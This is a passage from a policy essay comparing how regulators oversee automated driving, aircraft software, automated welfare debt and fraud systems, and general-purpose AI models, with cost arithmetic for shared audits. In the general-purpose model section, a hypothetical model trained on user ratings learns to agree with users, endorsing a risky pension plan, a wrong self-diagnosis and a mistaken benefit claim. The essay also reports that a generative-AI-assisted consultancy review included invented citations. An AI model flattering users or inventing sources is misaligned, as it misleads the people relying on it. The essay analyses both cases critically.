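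The technical service does much the same job as one of Malta's systems auditors, but there is no separate technology regulator between it and the lead authority. In a 2017 text on vehicle approval, the Council of the European Union describes technical services as testing "under the responsibility of type-approval authorities". The authority is still responsible for the approval if the technical service makes a mistake.

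A well-known weakness of the system is that manufacturers pay for the tests and can choose the country where they apply, so laboratories and authorities compete for their business. Fixed tests are also predictable. In 2015 US authorities revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and cut their pollution only while it lasted, so laboratories may have measured the emissions correctly even though the cars polluted more on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, including many that European authorities had approved.

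The Council's text called for regular audits of production and stricter rules on the competence of technical services. The EU regulation that followed in 2018 also requires national authorities to test vehicles already on the market and lets the European Commission order recalls.

### From a fixed test to a safety case

A single test can measure a car's braking distance but can't show that the car drives itself safely. Road testing it for long enough to find out is rarely practical. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres. An automated car with the same crash rate would have about a 5% chance (e^-3) of covering 300 million kilometres without one. A company would therefore need roughly 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash to be 95% confident that its car was no worse than a human driver, and a major software update might force it to start again.

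Regulators have responded by asking for a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles already combine tests with this kind of documentation. According to the legal text on EUR-Lex, the manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk in relevant situations throughout the system's life. The manufacturer must also have a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding hazards, controlling changes and responding to incidents.

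The new UN rules on automated driving take the same approach. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main requirements. The manufacturer must have an audited safety management system covering the driving system's whole life. It must test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible. Once the vehicle is on sale, the manufacturer must monitor and report on its performance, and the vehicle must record data relevant to safety.

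For example, a company might claim that its driverless taxi can stop for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. It supports the claim with 50,000 simulated encounters and 200 track tests with a dummy. In the simulator, the taxi stops within 20 metres on a wet road, but on the track it needs 26. An assessor who compares the two should reject the simulated results for wet roads, even if the taxi avoided every simulated pedestrian. The company could correct the simulator and repeat the tests, or it could agree not to run the taxi in heavy rain.

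The UN rules require an automated driving system to drive at least as well as a competent human. This is an advantage over Malta's blueprint, in which the operator largely sets the limits for its own system. But assessors can disagree about what a competent driver would do. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told a UN meeting that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that in September 2026 the UN was still revising its guidance on how to apply the rules consistently.

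Differences in judgement matter more because countries accept one another's approvals. If one authority approves a vehicle on a weak safety case, it can be sold in many other countries. At a meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on authorities' competences also covered countries that receive vehicles approved elsewhere. The British representative replied that it covered only the authority that grants the approval, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

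The rules are technology-based in that they apply only when a system does the driving. But Siddartha Khastgir, an engineer quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls them "technology neutral and use-case agnostic". A company must meet the same standard whether its software learned from data or follows rules that engineers wrote, and whether the vehicle is a taxi or a lorry.

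### The UN rules in late 2026

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026 in two votes, each under a different agreement. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted on their version, all in favour. The United States, Canada and China, which do not belong to that agreement, voted on an identical text under a second agreement, which does not oblige countries to accept one another's approvals. China is preparing a national regulation with additional and more detailed provisions.

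The version under the 1958 agreement, draft UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect six months after that date unless more than one-fifth of them object by then. Blocking it would take objections from 13 of the 62 parties, which seems unlikely after a unanimous vote. January 2027 is the realistic date for this version, although in June UN News expected the new rules to take effect in about a month.

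There is therefore no record yet of how authorities use the regulation or how often they reject a safety case. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of a framework and not "the definitive validation of this technology" (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)).

### Britain separates the vehicle from its operator

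Britain leaves most uses of AI to general laws and existing regulators, but it wrote a statute for automated driving. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle to drive itself if it can do so safely and legally. The vehicle will normally need type approval as well. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must take continuing responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The Act calls this company the authorised self-driving entity.

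A service with nobody in the vehicle who can take over also needs a licensed operator. Suppose a driverless taxi stops on a railway crossing and the operator's staff take eight minutes to send help. The authorised entity must explain why the software stopped the taxi there, and the operator must explain the delay. The authorities can act against either company, and the operator cannot be excused for the delay because the vehicle had passed its technical checks.

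Ministers must publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to give false safety information or withhold relevant information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. This gives them a strong reason to report bad test results. In 2025 the government planned to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxis and buses before then, so the main provisions have little track record yet.

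### The United States relies on self-certification

American car manufacturers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, and they don't need federal approval before selling it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test vehicles afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls. Its standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, but none has set a general test of how well an automated system must drive. States can require their own permits, as California does for driverless taxis.

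Since 2021 NHTSA has ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The reports can reveal a fault that the manufacturer's tests missed, but they cannot be used alone to calculate crash rates, because companies need not report how far their vehicles travel. A fleet with 40 crashes in 10 million kilometres would look worse than one with 20 crashes in 1 million kilometres, although its crash rate is one-fifth as high.

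The accuracy of the reports also depends on the company's honesty. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks, and Cruise later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. An authority that relies only on the company's account of an incident may miss the most important part, so it needs access to the recorded data.

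NHTSA is also updating its guidance for automated driving, and the update may cover safety management systems. The guidance is voluntary, and the public can comment until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

### The software on the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before airlines can fly the aircraft. US law lets the FAA delegate parts of this work to qualified private individuals, including a manufacturer's employees. Boeing had a unit of about 1,500 employees for this work. The FAA had authorised some of them to decide on its behalf whether parts of a design met its rules.

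The MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, was a new version of an airliner from 1967. Its larger engines, mounted in a different position, could push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but the software acted on the reading from only one.

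On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS soon after take-off from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and all 157 people aboard died. MCAS was conventional flight-control software and did not learn from data, so a law that covered only AI would probably not have applied to it.

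### What did not reach the regulator

Two investigative reports found that the FAA lacked important information about MCAS. The FAA commissioned the first, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), from specialists at the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Democratic staff wrote the second, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and is much harsher in tone.

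The House Committee found several occasions on which Boeing employees with delegated authority knew of a problem or a plan that mattered to the FAA:

| When | What people at Boeing knew | What the House investigators found about disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that any of the four delegated employees who knew told the FAA |
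| 2013 | Staff planned to present MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training | No evidence that the delegated employee who agreed to the plan told the FAA |
| 2016 | A delegated employee worried about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | The employee raised this inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA |
| March 2016 | Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed | FAA officials let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual hours later, and did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash |
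| 2017–2018 | Boeing delivered aircraft on which a warning about conflicting sensor readings did not work | A delegated employee who knew took no action to inform the FAA |

Not all of these omissions broke the rules. For example, Boeing had no duty to disclose the 2012 simulator result, so an audit that checked only whether Boeing had submitted every required document could have missed it.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing did not update its certification plans or some safety documents when it extended MCAS to low speeds. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design, and descriptions of the software were scattered across several documents. Some FAA staff knew that MCAS existed, but the agency's technical experts could not have learned from the certification papers which signals the software used or how far it could move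 the stabiliser.

The FAA could have reviewed MCAS more closely. It first kept the review of the main MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated it to Boeing. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to cover five families of airliner. The reviewers believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

An assumption about how quickly pilots react also escaped proper scrutiny. The checker was applying the FAA's own guidance for test flights, which allowed a pilot one second to recognise a failure and three more to react. Manufacturers used this as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome. A pilot who took 10 seconds would face more than twice as much movement. The guidance was poor, since the reviewers found no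 studies that supported the four-second figure and several that found much slower reactions.

The FAA's rule for modified aircraft made such problems harder to see. It required Boeing to assess the changed parts and those affected by the change, but not every interaction across the aircraft. The reviewers found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule. They warned that complying with every regulation does not necessarily make a complex aircraft safe.

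Delegated employees also worked under pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the House Committee. Under Boeing's procedures, engineers had to try to resolve difficulties within the company before they approached the FAA. FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's own technical experts and sided with Boeing.

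### The 2020 reform

The *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which the US Congress passed in December 2020, kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA must now approve each delegated employee directly and appoint safety advisers who stay in touch with them throughout a project, as Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform* explains. Supervisors who interfere with these employees' work face civil penalties.

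Congress also removed a requirement that the FAA "delegate fully" the functions listed in a manufacturer's procedures manual, according to the legal notes on CustomsMobile. This gives the FAA more freedom to keep the most safety-critical work for itself.

The Act also requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and to assess the safety of flight controls on every new or modified design, using realistic assumptions about how pilots respond to warnings. AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* reports that Congress authorised more than $75 million over three years for the FAA to recruit and keep technical experts.

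The reform did not end the conflict of interest. According to staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing improperly influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, even while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. An expert panel required by the 2020 Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation. Managers could still affect the pay of the unit's employees and their risk of being laid off.

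### Delegating a check safely

The MAX crashes do not justify ending all delegation. Most aviation authorities delegate work, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that even extensive delegation could be safe with enough oversight. Without delegation, a regulator would need thousands of specialists, many with skills that manufacturers also want.

The person who checks a system must be able to report problems without risking a job or a contract. A car-testing laboratory is more independent than a Boeing engineer because it can usually survive losing one customer. The authority can reduce the pressure on either by approving individual assessors, speaking to them directly and requiring a reason whenever a manufacturer replaces one. It could also choose the assessor itself and charge the manufacturer.

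An independent checker would still have missed the MCAS redesign if Boeing had supplied only the old description. The reviewers therefore recommended that manufacturers highlight every change in function as early as possible, however dangerous they first think it is. This is better than asking only for "significant" changes, because Boeing had treated MCAS as a modest addition to an existing system. A driverless car company could likewise report any software update that changes the sensors a function uses, the conditions in which it operates or how strongly it can brake and steer.

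Disclosure has to continue once the system is in use. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on another flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem, and the crew cut electrical power to the stabiliser and landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log, but not the stabiliser's movement or how the crew had stopped it. The next crew therefore did not know how the previous crew had dealt with the fault.

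The lead authority also needs enough experts to question what it receives. Some aviation authorities publish criteria for choosing which items to review themselves, such as how critical or novel a feature is, or how similar features have performed. These criteria help a small staff concentrate on the greatest risks, but they depend on the manufacturer describing the feature honestly. The authority should therefore also examine a random sample of the work it has delegated. A 10% sample of safety documents has only a one-in-ten chance of including any particular document, so sampling is better for checking the reviewer's general standards than for finding a single dangerous fault. For software that can override a pilot or driver, the authority should review the full analysis itself.

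## Welfare: automated debt and fraud decisions in Australia and the Netherlands

A welfare department often needs no outside approval, whereas Boeing needed the FAA's, even though the FAA did not examine MCAS closely enough. The department pays the benefit, runs the software, decides who owes money and hears the first complaints. In the Maltese design, a lead authority requires an operator to get a technical check. A department that was both lead authority and operator would have to order a check on itself and then decide whether to act on a bad result.

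### How averaging created debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink programme, compared the earnings recipients had reported with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on each fortnight's earnings, but the tax figures covered a period of employment, often a full year. If the department had no fortnightly figures, it divided the total evenly across the period.

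In a simplified example, a casual worker has plenty of shifts for half the year and none for the other half. The worker claims nothing while working, then claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in a fortnight.

| Each fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | $500 |
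| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit the averaged figure allows | None claimed | $50 |

The worker was entitled to the full $500 each time. After averaging, the department would calculate an overpayment of $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 over the 13 fortnights. If the worker didn't answer the department's letters, the original online system would add a 10% recovery fee, bringing the bill to $6,435.

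The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office investigates complaints about federal agencies, found cases like this. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn 2017) describes a security guard with irregular shifts who accepted the tax office's figure online because it was the correct annual total. The department billed him $3,777.43, then reduced the debt to zero after he supplied more detail. A woman's debt fell from $5,874.53 to zero, and a third person's fell from $2,203.24 to $332.21. Averaging could also understate a debt, for example if someone had failed to report a few well-paid fortnights.

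Irregular income was normal among the people affected. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed government data for the later inquiry, reports in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that only about 5% of people with earnings while on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, had a stable income over the year. Among those on youth payments, the share was below 3%.

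Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but only as a last resort. Each year they found roughly 300,000 mismatches between benefit and tax records and investigated about 20,000 of them. An officer asked the person for payslips and, if necessary, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Under Robodebt, the department stopped asking employers and left people to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for work they had done six or seven years earlier. The tax office told people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years. The new process took less staff time, so the department could plan about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17.

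### Warnings, findings and settlements

The government received legal warnings before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, the social services minister, Scott Morrison, received a document stating that the plan would need new legislation. By March, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging. Ministers expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years.

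Deanna Amato, who had worked full-time for half a year before becoming a student, brought a test case in 2019 that led the government to admit debts like hers were unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

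Figures for the scale of Robodebt vary. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) reports that the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) gives a higher count of 526,000 people, with 794,000 debts.

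A first class action settlement in 2021 paid about $112 million. The inquiry then published thousands of documents that the claimants had never seen, and they used these to allege misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials knew their actions were unlawful, or recklessly ignored the possibility, and harmed people as a result. The parties settled again, so no court ruled on that claim. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further payment of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. Beach noted many documented deaths connected to Robodebt claims, and the settlement covers some bereaved people who developed a psychiatric illness.

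Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 people registered for a share of the settlement. They can seek a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, depending on their circumstances, or ask for an individual assessment. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments from mid-2028. Carney calculates that refunds, cancelled debts and settlements total $2.4 billion, well above the savings ministers had expected.

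### Simple arithmetic and an accurate description

Robodebt calculated debts using only division, subtraction and a table of benefit rates, so a law limited to AI could easily have failed to cover it. The EU AI Act lists public benefits among its high-risk uses, but a fixed calculation probably would not count as AI under the Act.

Even a law on automated decisions would not have covered the first year. Before the online system was ready, the department selected 100,000 cases for staff to average people's income by hand. A person who received a false debt from an official in 2015 had the same complaint as someone who received one from a computer in 2016. This strongly supports regulating by activity, because the duty to calculate benefits from actual fortnightly income applied in both cases. But the duty still had to be enforced, and the department that owed it also decided whether it had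 complied.

An auditor who checked the code against its blueprint could also have passed the system. If the blueprint had stated that the software would divide a person's taxable pay by the number of fortnights, recalculate the benefit and issue a bill for the difference, the auditor could have confirmed that it did.

Glenn's office examined the rules behind the software and was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. This was true in the narrow sense that the arithmetic was right. The office warned that incomplete information could distort a debt, and recommended a full evaluation before the department expanded the system. But its report concentrated on whether people could understand and use the system, and did not mention that the debts might be unlawful.

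The department could also offer the reassurance that about 20% of the people it contacted turned out to owe nothing, much the same share as under the old manual process. Glenn rejected press reports that called this an error rate, and he was right in the sense that asking someone to explain a mismatch is not the same as billing them wrongly. But the figure didn't measure how many of the other 80% had received false debts, because if someone never opened the letter, the system averaged their income and the case counted as a debt.

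### SyRI and the childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit and tax fraud. From 2014, SyRI combined personal data from different government databases to find profiles that seemed unlikely and might deserve investigation, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020). Civil rights groups challenged the system in court.

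On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The state had kept the risk model secret, so neither the judges nor the people it profiled could check how it worked. The claimants did not have to prove that SyRI had chosen the wrong people, because the court could decide the case on the legislation, which allowed a serious intrusion into private life without enough openness or protection. A technical audit might have shown how accurate SyRI was, but the legislation would still have lacked those safeguards.

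The childcare benefits scandal did far more damage. The Dutch tax authority's benefits office paid parents part of the cost of childcare, recovered overpayments and checked compliance with the rules. About 583,000 households received the benefit, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the national data protection authority. The office wrongly treated tens of thousands of families as fraudsters or demanded money they could not repay. Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

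A risk model helped officials choose whom to investigate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes it as a self-learning system that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model learned from past correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had a second nationality. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International found that they were not told why an application had scored highly. They therefore had little chance of noticing that nationality had raised the score.

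The amount families had to repay depended on how the tax authority interpreted the law, not on the model. For years the authority held that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of childcare costs were entitled to none of the benefit. A family that received €12,000 towards childcare costing €14,000, and had receipts for only €1,500 of its own €2,000 share, could owe the whole €12,000 because it could not prove it had paid the remaining €500. The highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019. Many families also came under suspicion without any use of the model, because officials were investigating their childcare agency.

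The office's choice of families and its repayment demands both needed correcting. Choosing families at random would have stopped it from singling out people with a second nationality, but a missing receipt could still have ruined a family. If it had kept the model and demanded only the €500 in doubt, the debts would have been much smaller, but it would still have discriminated in choosing whom to check. A parliamentary inquiry in 2024 took a similarly broad view and blamed politicians, administrators and judges, according to BTW Media.

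### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a better fraud model, called Smart Check. It would score new welfare applications and flag some for a member of staff to investigate, so the model would not itself refuse anyone.

The City of Amsterdam recorded in its public register of algorithms that Smart Check used 15 data points and learned from past cases. The city left out nationality, gender and age, and chose a model that adds up a separate contribution from each factor, so that staff could see what had raised a person's score. It consulted outside experts and a council of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council opposed the project but had only an advisory role.

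The model did not use nationality, but in early tests it still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. Other data, such as a person's past addresses, can act as a proxy for nationality. The city measured how often the model flagged people whose applications were in order. If it flagged 150 of 1,000 such applicants from one group and 100 of 1,000 from the other, the rates of wrongful suspicion would be 15% and 10%.

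The city corrected for this by reweighting the training data. A past case with a weight of 0.5 influences the model half as much as an ordinary one, so developers can give less weight to cases that lead the model to flag one group too readily. The gap by nationality then largely disappeared in the city's tests. The city stated in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better than staff at choosing applications to investigate.

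The pilot on live applications in 2023 contradicted both claims. The model was biased again, but now it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The city abandoned the model. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* is the most detailed outside analysis. The city gave the reporters the documents and code they asked for, which was unusual. Rotterdam had told them that it never tested whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

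A correction that works on old data can fail on new applicants. The training cases came from past investigations, and caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so the cases were not a random sample of applicants. Balancing the errors among them does not guarantee balance among all new applicants. A short pilot also contains fairly few wrongful flags in each group, so chance could explain part of the reversal.

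Smart Check's failure doesn't prove that a fair fraud model is impossible, though it is sometimes taken that way, because it was one city's attempt with one design. It also doesn't show that caseworkers are fair, since the city's earlier analysis had found more unequal treatment under existing practice. Amsterdam did well to treat the pilot as a real test. It had promised to decide afterwards whether the new method was better for residents, and it accepted a disappointing result after spending years on the project. But nobody outside the city could have forced it to stop, and an administration under more pressure to save money might have called the pilot a success.

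### Who could act as an independent lead authority

Several bodies outside these departments had some power over them:

| Body | Main power | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Australian tribunal | Overturn one person's debt | Ruled against Robodebt about 210 times |
| Courts | Declare a decision or a law unlawful | Helped end Robodebt in 2019 and SyRI in 2020 |
| Ombudsman | Investigate and recommend | Obtained changes to Robodebt's letters and online system |
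| Dutch data protection authority | Order changes and impose fines | Fined the finance minister over the childcare case |
| Public auditor | Examine records and report to parliament | Played no comparable part in stopping these schemes |

The tribunal understood the problem early and repeatedly threw out debts based on averaging, but its first-level rulings were private and applied only to the person who had complained. Carney writes that the department appealed none of them. An appeal would have led to a public hearing and perhaps a ruling that applied to everyone, and the Royal Commission found that the department had deliberately avoided this. Only about one in 2,000 Robodebts reached the tribunal.

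A court's ruling is much harder to ignore, and the Australian and Dutch cases each ended a scheme. But a court can't act until someone with the money, time and evidence sues. Robodebt had been running for about four years by the time of Amato's case.

The ombudsman could start an investigation without waiting for a lawsuit and could demand information, but could not order the department to stop. In April 2019, about seven months before the scheme ended, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on the earlier recommendations. According to Carney, the Royal Commission found that the office had left strong powers unused and kept its doubts about legality out of its reports, because of a culture of staying on good terms with the government. A law passed in 2025 requires officials to help the ombudsman and improves access to records. That should help a determined ombudsman,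 though Carney doubts new powers will be enough if the old culture survives.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), had stronger sanctions. In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* of 25 November 2021, it fined the finance minister €2.75 million. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the tax authority had already stopped using nationality in the risk model in October 2018, so the fine came too late to protect anyone from that practice. Earlier in 2021, the IAPP reported that the AP had lacked the staff to finish its investigation in time to issue a fine. Pinsent Masons also notes that the money went back into the general budget that funds the tax authority. An early order to stop using the data would have been more useful than a fine. But the AP's remit was personal data, so it could not have changed the rule that turned a missing receipt into a €12,000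 debt.

A public auditor is probably best placed to examine a scheme before many people complain, because auditors can choose their own subjects and are used to reading government records. Carney favours strong, regular audits by an outside office for this reason. But an auditor normally reports to parliament and leaves ministers to act.

None of these bodies could quickly halt a doubtful scheme for everyone while someone examined it. An independent lead authority for welfare would need that power. It would also need to see the department's legal advice, since Robodebt's most serious fault was already recorded there in 2014. The Royal Commission recommended that proposals to Cabinet include any legal advice on the need for new legislation. It also asked the government to consider a body to audit the technical side and fairness of automated decisions. Carney found that, by mid-2026, the government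 had promised a framework for automated decisions but had not created the audit body.

### What a technical review can still find

The right technical check could have exposed Robodebt quickly. A reviewer could have taken 500 people whose payslips the department already held, calculated their debts by averaging and then again from actual earnings, and counted how often the two results differed. Glenn's office asked the department whether it had modelled how many debts were too high or too low, and it had not. His report suggested testing a sizeable sample, but by then the department had already sent many thousands of debt notices.

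Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, a more recent example, suspends or cancels payments to unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to meet other requirements. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* examined why the employment department had failed to update its procedures to reflect a change in the law that the department itself had developed. The press had also reported computer faults dating back to 2018 that led to wrong suspensions and cancellations.

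The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system. The department's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework* sets out a scope that included the legislation, the department's guidelines, the business rules and the software, which was broader than comparing code with its description. Deloitte found that the system had become increasingly unstable and more likely to produce flawed decisions, as iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports. Brookes' *'Failure on top of failure'* reports that after six months Deloitte could not assure the department that the automated decisions were valid, and that the department had left serious defects unaddressed for years.

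The first version of the review cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from Amato's court case. Deloitte had used generative AI in preparing it. Deloitte (2025) apologised to the head of the department that October, and the department published a corrected version. The findings about the computer system did not depend on those citations and should not be dismissed because of them, but an authority has good reason to check a reviewer's evidence before relying on it. The department had also chosen and paid the reviewer, and it ordered the review only after problems with the system became known.

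## General-purpose models that serve every sector

The welfare departments in Australia and the Netherlands controlled the software they used, but many organisations now rent a general-purpose model from an outside developer. The same model may power a bank's adviser, a clinic's assistant and a benefits office's help desk. Each customer has its own regulator, but none of these regulators supervises the developer. This is the strongest argument for attaching some duties to the technology itself.

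### What a sector regulator cannot see

Each customer writes its own instructions for the model, connects it to its own records and decides which answers staff will check. A sector regulator can examine all of this. But the developer chose the training data, taught the model to refuse certain requests and can replace it with a new version at short notice. If a bank supervisor asks the bank about these choices, the bank may know little more than the supervisor does. The supervisor could make the bank drop the model, but rival developers may disclose just as little.

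Suppose the developer trains the model on users' ratings, and it learns to agree with users because they rate agreement highly. The bank's adviser endorses a customer's plan to put his whole pension into one share. The clinic's assistant accepts a patient's mistaken self-diagnosis. The benefits office's help desk agrees with a claimant who wrongly thinks she need not report a part-time job. Three regulators might treat these as separate local errors, while a body that saw all of them could find the common cause, though only the developer could retrain the model.

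Ellul and colleagues asked whether anyone needed to regulate shared software that was "agnostic to the application above". The question is reasonable for a program that fits curves to data, but a general-purpose model is less neutral because the tendencies it acquired in training affect its behaviour in every application.

Ellul and colleagues also explicitly set aside artificial general intelligence. Whether or not the general-purpose models of 2026 count as general intelligence, they are far broader than the film recommenders and scoring systems the paper discusses. The paper is therefore weak evidence against imposing duties on the developers of such models.

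### Sharing the cost of an audit

Suppose six sectors use the same model, and a full audit costs 12 units. Separate audits would cost 72 units in total. Sharing one audit of the model for 10 units, and auditing each sector's own use for 2 more, would cost 22.

The saving shrinks as the use audits get more expensive. If each cost 9 units, the total would be 64, and above about 10.3 units each, the shared arrangement would cost more than six full audits. A hospital might well need an expensive use audit, because it has to test the assistant with its own patients and staff.

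A shared audit would miss faults that arise in a particular use. A clinic might give the model an outdated list of drug doses, a bank might instruct it to favour the bank's own funds, and a benefits office might offer it in a language the auditor never tested. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites Epic's sepsis model, which did worse in hospitals than in its developer's tests.

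Sharing also removes some useful repetition. Suppose each auditor has a 70% chance of finding a certain fault in the model. A single shared audit would miss it 30% of the time. Six independent auditors would all miss it less than 0.1% of the time (0.3^6). Real auditors use similar methods, though, and would tend to miss the same things. The sectors could spend some of the 50 units they saved on a second auditor who uses different methods. That would bring the total to 32 units and, if the two audits were independent, cut the chance of missing the fault to 9%.

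The lead authorities would also need to know which version the auditor had examined. A bank that passed its use audit in March might be running a different model by May, so the developer would have to announce changes early enough for customers to test them.

### Two precedents from finance

Financial regulators have already faced this problem with cloud computing. If hundreds of banks rent servers from one company, a failure at that company could stop payments across a country. But bank supervisors traditionally had power only over the banks.

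Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to manage the risks from their technology suppliers and keep a register of their contracts with them. The three EU-level financial supervisors use these registers to identify suppliers whose failure could harm the financial system. In November 2025 they designated 19 such suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

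One of the three supervisors takes the lead for each supplier. It can demand information, inspect premises and make recommendations. If a supplier obstructs this work, the lead supervisor can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for up to six months. For a supplier with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, that is up to €1 million a day.

The supplier does not have to accept the recommendations. If it refuses, national authorities can tell financial firms to take the risk into account and, as a last resort, to suspend or end their use of the service. That threat is strong against a small supplier but less convincing against one that hundreds of banks could not quickly replace.

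British law gives regulators more direct power. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority can then make rules for the supplier's services to financial firms, investigate it and give it directions. Their rules took effect in January 2025 but apply only to designated suppliers. A year later the Treasury had designated none, as the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026).

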